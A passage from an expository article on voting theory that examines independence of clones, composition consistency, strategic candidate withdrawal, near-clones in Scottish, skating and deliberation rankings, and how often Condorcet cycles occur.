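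An outright winner can lose in the same way. The article demonstrates this with plurality voting, which is monotonic before the repair:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | a1, a2, a3, b |
| 4 | a3, a1, a2, b |
| 2 | a2, a3, a1, b |
| 3 | b, a1, a2, a3 |

The three clones together beat b by 8 to 3. Among the clones, a1 has five first places, a3 has four and a2 has two, so a1 wins. But if one of the last three voters moves a1 to the top, b separates the clones on that ballot and the method becomes ordinary plurality, which a3 wins with four votes to a1's three. A twelfth voter with the ranking a1, b, a2, a3 would also make a1 lose, and so would get a better result by not voting.

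Even a hopeless candidate can affect the result. If 13 of the 15 voters rank a new candidate z last, and two voters with the order b, c, a1, a2 put z just above a2, every other candidate beats z by at least 13 to 2. But z separates a1 and a2 on two ballots, so they are no longer clones, and the repaired Schulze method elects both. Without z it elects only a1.

The article proposes weaker versions of monotonicity and two other properties, which apply only to changes that leave the clone sets intact, and proves that the repair preserves these weaker versions. The justification is that clone sets reflect the candidates' real positions, so no realistic change in the ballots would alter them. This is hard to accept for a large electorate, where a single eccentric ballot can break up any clone set, and for the same reason the repair would rarely have any effect in a political election. According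 to the article, the repair is more useful where copies are easy to make and the voters are not people, as when several search algorithms rank duplicated web pages, or several benchmarks rank variants of the same AI model.

Ranked pairs with ties broken by one voter's ballot seems the better choice if composition consistency matters, because it elects the best clone without needing to identify the clones. Its drawback is that it loses anonymity, but only when there are ties.

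### When a loser can gain by withdrawing

A candidate who expects to lose may still care who wins, and could withdraw to try to change the result. In *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001) studied elections in which candidates, like voters, have preferences about the outcome. All candidates like themselves best but may rank the others in any order. A method is candidate stable if, when everybody is running, nobody can get a winner they prefer by withdrawing. Dutta and colleagues proved that, with three or more candidates, the only candidate-stable methods that elect any candidate whom all voters rank first are dictatorships, in which one particular voter's ballot decides every election.

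Because majorities can form cycles, no Condorcet method can ensure that a candidate never gains by withdrawing. In the first section's cycle of A, B and C, ranked pairs, the Schulze method and minimax all elect A, but C wins if B withdraws. All 33 of B's supporters prefer C to A, so B may well prefer C too, and would then gain by withdrawing. Independence of clones does not prevent this, because a three-candidate cycle contains no clones.

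When there is a Condorcet winner, as in nearly all the American elections in *BallotRank*, a loser's withdrawal does not change who wins under a Condorcet method.

*From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* avoids the theorem by restricting candidates' preferences. It assumes that each candidate wants the winner to be as close to them as possible, where the distance between two candidates is the size of the smallest clone set containing both, minus one. The set of all candidates counts as a clone set here. In the 12-voter profile above, a1 and a2 are at distance 1, and every other pair is at distance 3.

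Under plurality voting, b wins that election with four votes. If a2 withdraws, a1 wins with five, and a2 prefers that, so plurality is not candidate stable even with the restriction. But if the method is independent of clones, running is a dominant strategy, which means it is at least as good for the candidate as staying out, whatever the others do.

To see why, suppose that c wins without a, and that b wins once a enters. Take any clone set that contains both a and c. Since c won before a entered, independence of clones requires a member of this set to win afterwards, so the set must also contain b. This holds for every clone set containing a and c, so b is at least as close to a as c is. A candidate who enters therefore either wins, leaves the winner unchanged, or replaces the winner with someone no further away.

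### What the candidates are assumed to want

The result depends heavily on the definition of distance. If a profile has no clones, the smallest clone set containing any two candidates is the set of all candidates, so all candidates are equally far apart. In the model, candidates who cannot win then do not care who does. In the cycle of A, B and C, B is at distance 2 from both rivals, so B has nothing to gain by making C win instead of A, and the theorem of Dutta and colleagues therefore no longer applies.

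The same happens with Bush, Gore and Nader. If no two of them were clones, the model treats Nader as indifferent between Bush and Gore. But whether Nader should have withdrawn mattered only because many people thought that he, or at least his voters, preferred one to the other.

The definition can also group opposites, as the article acknowledges. In the earlier example where the extremists L at 0 and R at 100 are clones, the model wrongly assumes that L prefers R to the moderate at 45. The mistake does no harm here because L and R form a clone set of two, so L's withdrawal cannot change whether a moderate wins.

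That part of the argument needs no assumption about distances. If a candidate has a clone who stays in the race, then under any method that is independent of clones, withdrawing cannot make an outsider win or lose. It can only change which of the remaining clones wins. This requires at least three clones, as in the first 27-voter profile, where w, x and y form a cycle. The Schulze method elects w, but if x withdraws, y wins. So x still has a reason to withdraw if x prefers y to w. The model excludes this preference by placing all three at the same distance from one another.

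So a party that cares only about winning has no reason to limit the number of candidates it runs, provided that they are clones. Its members may care a great deal about which candidate wins, though, and the criterion does not guarantee that the same one will win when a clone enters or withdraws.

### When running is obviously safe

A candidate may have a dominant strategy without recognising it. Suppose the four candidates in the 12-voter profile decide at the same time whether to run under instant-runoff voting. If a1 runs, the worst outcome for a1 is that c wins, which happens if a2 also runs and b stays out. If a1 stays out, the best outcome is that a2 wins, which happens if everybody else runs. Since a1 prefers a2 to c, a cautious candidate who compares these two cases might stay out, although running is never worse than staying out, whatever the others decide.

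The economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard in 2017. A strategy is obviously dominant if, from the moment the player has to choose, its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the best possible outcome of any alternative. Running is not obviously dominant for a1.

Running becomes obviously dominant if candidates can decide later. The count goes down the tree of clone sets, and candidates decide whether to run only when it reaches the branching point directly above them. In the example, b and c decide at the top. If the pair wins there, a1 and a2 decide next, when one of them is already certain to win as long as at least one runs. The worst outcome for a1 if it runs is that a2 wins, which is also the best outcome for a1 if it stays out. The article proves that running is obviously dominant for every candidate in such a count. For a composition-consistent method, the count down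 the tree always gives the same winner as the ordinary count.

For b and c, however, the proof again relies on the assumption of indifference. When they decide, any of the other candidates may still win, and running is obviously safe for them only because in the model they have no preference among those candidates.

This standard differs from the "obvious" independence of clones that Berker and colleagues defined in 2022. The later article in effect treats the two as identical, because it equates the 2022 definition with composition consistency. That is wrong if Berker and colleagues are right that instant-runoff voting meets their definition, since instant-runoff voting is not composition consistent.

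An organiser could print only party names on the ballot and then let the whole electorate choose among the winning party's candidates. Under a composition-consistent method, the result would be the same as if the ballot had listed every candidate, as long as every voter ranked each party's members together. Under a method that is independent of clones but not composition-consistent, the second vote could change which member wins, as it would for a1 and a2.

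### Costs the model leaves out

The model assumes that running costs nothing and that the ballots do not depend on who runs. The article names a fixed campaign budget as one reason a party might still want a single candidate. Suppose a party would beat its opponent by 52 to 48 if it spent all its money on one candidate. If it divides the money between two clones, and the weaker campaigns lead three of those 52 voters to rank the opponent first, both clones lose by 51 to 49. They are still clones, but a method that is independent of clones will elect the opponent because the ballots have changed. Rivals in the same party may also damage each other by campaigning, and voters have to learn about more people.

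The conference version of *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* asks why the major American parties still hold primaries before instant-runoff elections, even though having a single nominee does not improve a party's chances. It suggests that independence of clones does not determine which of a party's candidates wins, and that the protection against vote splitting may not be obvious to candidates. Both may contribute, but the expense of running several campaigns is at least as simple an explanation, and changing the voting method would not remove that expense.

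## Near-clones in real and simulated ballots

The clone criterion protects a party that runs several candidates only if every voter ranks them next to each other. In a large electorate, at least one voter usually won't, and then the proofs for ranked pairs, the Schulze method and the other methods that satisfy the criterion don't apply. Delemazure examined what happens to candidates whom most voters, but not all, rank together.

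### Measuring closeness

Delemazure uses two measures of how close a pair of candidates is to being clones. The first is the share of voters who rank somebody between them, which is the share one would have to delete to make the pair exact clones. The second is the average number of candidates voters rank between them, which is the average number of swaps of neighbouring candidates needed per voter to bring the two together. Both are zero for exact clones.

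The measures can disagree about which pair is closer to being clones. Suppose ten voters rank 100 candidates. Five begin with a2, a1, a3, four begin with a1, a2, a3, and the last voter ranks a1 first, a3 second and a2 last. Only the last voter separates a1 from a2, but 98 candidates lie between them on that ballot, so the average is 9.8 swaps. Four voters separate a1 from a3, each by one candidate, so the average is 0.4.

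Some closeness between candidates is unavoidable, however people vote. A ballot that ranks seven candidates contains 21 pairs, six of them adjacent, so the average pair is adjacent on two sevenths of the ballots and separated on the other 71 percent. With four candidates, the average pair is adjacent on half the ballots, so at least one pair must be adjacent on half or more.

### Finding near-clones

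Janeczko, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Consistent Subelections*, showed that a computer can quickly find the group of candidates of a given size that the most voters rank consecutively. The program only needs to list the runs of that length on each ballot and count how often each group recurs. Among 5,000 people who ranked ten kinds of sushi, 38.5 percent put egg and cucumber roll, the only two vegetarian options, next to each other, compared with 20 percent for an average pair.

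In a 2017 experiment in Grenoble, people ranked the candidates for the French presidency. The closest pair was Nathalie Arthaud and Philippe Poutou, both on the far left, yet fewer than half of voters (46.7 percent) ranked them together. The closest group of three was Jean-Luc Mélenchon, Benoît Hamon and Emmanuel Macron, who ranged from the left to the centre-right and were together on 26.6 percent of ballots. Voters may rank candidates together because they see them as similar, or because they know too little about them to tell them apart.

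Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Imperfect Clones in Elections*, compared this kind of near-clone, which some voters recognise exactly, with a kind that every voter recognises roughly, meaning that no voter ranks more than q outsiders among the group's members. Deciding whether such a group of a given size exists is NP-complete, but manageable when q is small. Their algorithm starts with a run of consecutive candidates on one voter's ballot. If another voter spreads those candidates too widely, either the highest or the lowest of them on the second ballot doesn't belong, and the algorithm tries removing each.

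Dividing all the candidates into exact clone sets is easy, but dividing them into near-clone groups of up to three is NP-complete for both kinds of near-clone. This is an obstacle to merging near-clones before the count. Merging would also require someone to set a threshold for nearness, and a single ballot could then move a pair across it, which is the abruptness Tideman objected to.

### A few stray ballots

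The most direct extension of the criterion would treat near-clones exactly like clones. If either one withdraws, the same side must still win. Delemazure proves that this is impossible, even for pairs that almost nobody separates. Take these 101 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 50 | a, b, c |
| 50 | c, b, a |
| 1 | a, c, b |

Candidates b and c are exact clones, and only the last voter separates a from b. If a wins and then withdraws, its near-clone b should win, but c beats b by 51 to 50. If b wins and then withdraws, its clone c should win, but a beats c by 51 to 50. If c wins and then withdraws, its clone b should win, but a beats b by 51 to 50. Any method that follows the majority between two candidates must therefore break the rule. Replacing each 50 with a large enough number makes the share of voters who separate a from b as small as we like.

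Candidate a is the Condorcet winner, and c wins fairly if a withdraws, so this does not seem to be a fault in the methods. The rule is too demanding because it requires a winner's near-copy to win if the winner withdraws, however close the contest.

Delemazure therefore tries a weaker rule, under which at least one of the two near-clones must be able to withdraw without changing which side wins. It rules out elections in which two similar candidates both lose although either would have won alone. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method break this rule too once there are four candidates. With 1,300 voters, Delemazure's profile is:

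| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 644 | d, a, b, c |
| 637 | c, a, b, d |
| 10 | b, c, a, d |
| 4 | d, c, a, b |
| 3 | c, a, d, b |
| 2 | a, b, d, c |

Only 13 voters, or 1 percent, separate a from b. The margins are:

| Majority | Margin | Ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 1,280 | accept |
| b over c | 12 | accept |
| c over a | 8 | skip |
| a over d | 4 | accept |
| d over b | 2 | accept |

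Ranked pairs elects a. So does the Schulze method, because a's strongest paths to b, c and d have strengths of 1,280, 12 and 4, while the strongest paths back to a have strengths of 8, 8 and 2. If either near-clone, a or b, withdraws, their side loses. Without a, d beats b and ties with c, and both methods elect d. Without b, c beats a and ties with d, and both elect c.

The ten voters who rank the candidates b, c, a, d make b's margin against c 20 votes better than a's. Three other voters make a's margin against d six votes better than b's. These differences are enough for a and b to beat and lose to different opponents, because every contest except the one between them is nearly tied.

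Instant-runoff voting fails the weaker rule in a similar way. In another of Delemazure's profiles, only four voters rank another candidate between a and b, however large the electorate. When a and b both run, d is eliminated first and a wins. If either a or b withdraws, c is eliminated first instead, its ballots transfer to d, and d wins by one vote.

Larger margins allow a stronger guarantee. Suppose x is the Condorcet winner and s voters separate x from y. Each of these voters can add at most 2 to the difference between x's margin and y's margin against any outsider. If x beats every outsider by more than 2s votes, y beats them all too, so y wins under any Condorcet method if x withdraws. If y withdraws, x still wins. x needs more than 51 percent against each outsider when 1 percent of voters separate the pair, and more than 70 percent when 20 percent do.

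The Schulze method has a similar guarantee when the election has a cycle. Moving y next to x on the s ballots that separate them would make x and y exact clones and change no margin by more than 2s. Each path strength would then change by at most 2s, and the gap between any two by at most 4s. If the winner without y beats every other candidate on path strength by more than 4s, the same side wins when y enters.

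### Three candidates and small Smith sets

With three candidates, ranked pairs and the Schulze method always satisfy the weaker rule if there is a single winner. When there is a Condorcet winner, at least one of the near-clones loses, and removing it does not change the result. Otherwise, call the near-clones a and b and the third candidate c, and suppose that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. If c wins, it also wins without b, because it beats a. If a or b wins, b wins without a, because b beats c. Instant-runoff voting satisfies the rule if at most a third of the voters separate the near-clones, but can fail if more do.

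Delemazure extends the result for Condorcet methods to larger elections. If the number of voters is odd and the Smith set has at most three members, any method that always elects from the Smith set and ignores the candidates outside it satisfies the weaker rule. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method both do this. The result does not cover the 1,300-voter profile, where all four candidates are in the Smith set.

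The proof doesn't depend on the two candidates being similar, so the rule also holds for a pair with nothing in common. Delemazure therefore describes the three-candidate result as closer to a statement about removing losers than about clones. It is still unknown whether any sensible method satisfies even the weaker rule with four or more candidates, for some fixed degree of closeness. Delemazure suggests studying lotteries, in which a near-clone's withdrawal might be allowed to change the others' chances slightly.

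### Scottish wards, skating judges and small panels

To see how often these failures occur, Delemazure used three collections of real rankings. The first covers 1,070 Scottish council elections. These elections usually fill several seats, so parties often nominate more than one candidate. The second contains 48 figure skating contests, in which seven to nine judges ranked between 14 and 30 skaters. The third has 2,581 sets of rankings from an experiment on deliberation. In each set, a panel of five people ranked four statements that a language model had written from their opinions.

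No Scottish election contained a pair of exact clones. On average, 24 percent of voters separated the closest pair in an election, with 0.44 names between them per ballot. Of the pairs separated by at most a fifth of voters, 99.4 percent came from the same party. For the closest pair from different parties, the averages were 45 percent and 0.9 names.

Exact clones were common in the small groups, occurring in 22 of the skating contests (46 percent) and 943 of the deliberations (36.5 percent). Part of this is chance. If five people rank four statements at random, the chance that all five place a given pair next to each other is one in 32. There are six pairs, so nearly 19 percent of deliberations should have exact clones, minus a correction for those with more than one such pair. Delemazure's simulation of random rankings gives 17.3 percent. The excess in the deliberations probably reflects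 real similarity, since the model wrote all four statements from the same opinions.

Delemazure then removed candidates and recalculated the winner. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method satisfied the criterion. Near-clones here are pairs of candidates separated by at least one voter but no more than a fifth of voters. The last column gives the share of elections in which no loser's withdrawal changes the result.

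| Rankings | Method | Exact clones | Near-clones, either may leave | Near-clones, one may leave | All pairs, either may leave | Any loser may leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation | Instant-runoff | 100 | 85 | 96 | 62 | 90 |
| | Ranked pairs | 100 | 83 | 96 | 62 | 95 |
| | Borda | 91 | 71 | 93 | 54 | 78 |
| | Plurality | 91 | 73 | 92 | 48 | 74 |
| Skating | Instant-runoff | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92 | 100 |
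| | Ranked pairs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92 | 100 |
| | Borda | 100 | 100 | 100 | 91 | 96 |
| | Plurality | 100 | 100 | 100 | 91 | 96 |
| Scotland | Instant-runoff | – | 94 | 100 | 76 | 93 |
| | Ranked pairs | – | 94 | 100 | 78 | 98 |
| | Borda | – | 84 | 92 | 72 | 84 |
| | Plurality | – | 84 | 87 | 66 | 68 |

The caption of Delemazure's table describes these as the shares of cases in which the methods "break" the rules. This must be a mistake, because it would mean that instant-runoff voting, which is independent of clones, fails on every pair of exact clones.

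The two methods that protect exact clones also do better with near-clones, by about ten percentage points in the Scottish and deliberation rankings. The skating results are the same for all four methods, mostly because the judges largely agreed and there was a clear winner.

Ranked pairs still fails the stricter rule for 6 percent of Scottish near-clone pairs, but these failures are probably not spoiler effects. In 98 percent of the elections, removing a losing candidate never changes the result under ranked pairs, so most of the failures must come from removing the winner. These failures may occur because a well-known councillor's running mate is less popular than the councillor.

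The weaker rule is too easy to satisfy to be informative. All four methods satisfy it for at least 90 percent of all pairs, including pairs with nothing in common. Instant-runoff voting fails it less often for pairs of deliberation statements that every voter separated (3 percent) than for pairs that two in five voters separated (5 percent). When every voter separates two statements, one of them is often near the bottom of every ranking, so removing it changes nothing.

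Delemazure tested the version of ranked pairs that considers every order of tied contests, which can fail the criterion for exact clones. It did not fail for any of the 1,240 pairs of exact clones in the deliberations, even though five voters can produce only three different margins for the six contests, so some contests always have equal margins. The known counterexample has seven candidates, so four statements may be too few for a failure.

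Delemazure did not test the Schulze method, expecting it to behave much like ranked pairs, so it is missing from the table. The two methods probably do behave alike in the Scottish elections, but this is less certain for the deliberations, where equal margins are unavoidable and the methods treat them differently. The omission is unfortunate because the experiment used the Schulze method to combine the panels' rankings.

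The Scottish figures are also limited because Delemazure kept only complete rankings, although voters there may rank as few candidates as they like. This reduced the electorates from 664–14,217 voters to 43–2,905. Some of the excluded voters probably ranked a party's two candidates and nobody else, which keeps the pair together. Others ranked only one of the two, which separates them. We therefore can't tell whether the full set of ballots would contain closer pairs or looser ones.

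In *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025) used the same 1,070 elections but reached a different conclusion about the Borda count. They removed each candidate in turn and counted how many swaps separated the new order of the others from the old one. The Borda count was the most stable of their five methods, which included plurality and the single transferable vote, the multi-seat form of instant-runoff voting used in Scotland. But their score counts a change between fifth and sixth place as much as a change of winner, while Delemazure's depends only on the winner. Under Borda, a withdrawal can therefore change the winner even if the order as a whole stays fairly stable. Sana and colleagues tested no Condorcet methods.

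### How often there is a cycle

Removing a loser can change the winner under a Condorcet method only if there is no Condorcet winner, so the frequency of cycles and ties limits how often any of this matters. The 538 American elections and the online polls in *BallotRank* are familiar from the first section. The same article covers Scotland and Australia, and *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers a wider range of rankings, including sports results and lists of cities:

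| Rankings | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|
| 328 Australian elections | 100% |
| 538 American elections | 99.6% |
| 1,070 Scottish elections | 98.7% |
| Varied collection from 2022 | 86% |
| 22,309 online polls | 73.6% |
| City rankings in the 2022 collection | 37% |

Ties account for some of the lower figures. In the 2022 collection, another 8 percent of elections have an unbeaten candidate who ties with at least one other. For the city rankings, the figure is 28 percent.

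The two American exceptions were a Minneapolis council race in 2021 and an Oakland school board race in 2022. In Oakland, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. According to *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023), this was the first documented election without a Condorcet winner in which voters could rank every candidate. The Minneapolis ballot did not let voters rank all five candidates, and the cycle there might have disappeared if it had.

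*BallotRank* compares minimax, ranked pairs and the Schulze method on the 16 American and Scottish elections without a Condorcet winner. Apart from two ties, the three methods always agree, as they must when the cycle has only three candidates and no margins are equal. The winners it lists are less reliable. In Minneapolis, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. All three methods elect Arab if wins are measured by margins, but the article lists Worlobah. It also lists Flanagan for the Govan election, where the margins favour Dornan. Both differences might arise from measuring each win by the number of votes for the winner instead of the margin, since many ballots were incomplete.

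### Simulated elections and the case for minimax

Since real cycles are so rare, researchers often use simulated ballots to compare methods. Wright (2009), in *Objective Measures of Preferential Ballot Voting Systems*, an undergraduate thesis, simulated elections in which 1,001 voters ranked the candidates at random, with 100,000 elections for three candidates and 10,000 for seven. The table shows how often pairs of methods elected the same winner, along with the share of random elections that have a Condorcet winner, which Wright took from earlier work:

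| Candidates | Condorcet winner | Schulze and minimax | Schulze and ranked pairs | Ranked pairs and minimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 82.5% | 99.7% | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 5 | 74.9% | 99.2% | 96.0% | 95.3% |
| 6 | 68.5% | 99.1% | 93.0% | 92.3% |
| 7 | 63.1% | 98.9% | 90.0% | 89.1% |

Schulze cites the figure of almost 99 percent to show how little his method differs from minimax. The overall agreement rates make the methods look more alike than they are in a cycle, because they include elections with a Condorcet winner, where the methods always agree. With seven candidates, about 37 percent of the random elections have no Condorcet winner. Among those, the Schulze method disagrees with minimax about 3 percent of the time and with ranked pairs about 27 percent of the time.

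Random voters also produce far more cycles than real ones. The Scottish elections had seven candidates on average, and only 1.3 percent lacked a Condorcet winner. Wright chose random ballots partly as a worst case. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method would disagree much less often in public elections.

Minimax can elect an outsider when three clones beat one another in a cycle, and this bears on whether that failure matters in practice. Tideman thought it might not, because such failures seemed so improbable. In every one he had found, the clones formed a cycle, and either that cycle was inside a larger one or the clones beat an outsider by less than the weakest win among themselves.

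Wright's simulations support this only indirectly, because 1,001 random voters practically never produce exact clones. Under the Schulze method, a clone's withdrawal never changes the winning side, so minimax can fail only if its winner differs from the Schulze winner before or after the withdrawal.

Suppose a large electorate ranks three clones in random order, and each voter randomly puts a single outsider above or below all of them. The clones form a cycle about 8.8 percent of the time. A rough calculation suggests that in about 7 percent of those cases the outsider loses to the clones by less than the weakest win in the cycle, so minimax elects it. Minimax would therefore fail in about six of every 1,000 such elections. The rate would be lower if real clones form cycles as rarely as other candidates do.

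Wright recommends minimax over ranked pairs and the Schulze method because it is the easiest of the three to explain to a sceptical public. Darlington (2018), in *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?*, reports simulations in which minimax picked better winners than 11 other methods.

These arguments are convincing for elections of people, where nobody controls how the voters rank three similar candidates. They are weaker for votes on proposals, because an opponent can design versions that divide the supporters. Suppose a club has three branches of 33 members, and 60 of the 99 members want a new clubhouse wherever it is built. An opponent moves to list three sites on the ballot, A, B and C, one near each branch. The first branch prefers the sites in the order A, B, C; the second, B, C, A; and the third, C, A, B. In each branch, 20 members rank all three sites above building nothing,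 and 13 rank all three below it.

Each site then beats one other by 66 to 33 and beats building nothing by 60 to 39. Each site's worst defeat is by 33 votes, while building nothing loses by only 21, so minimax elects building nothing. With only one or two sites on the ballot, a site would win. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method elect one of the three sites, although the club would still need to break the tie among them.
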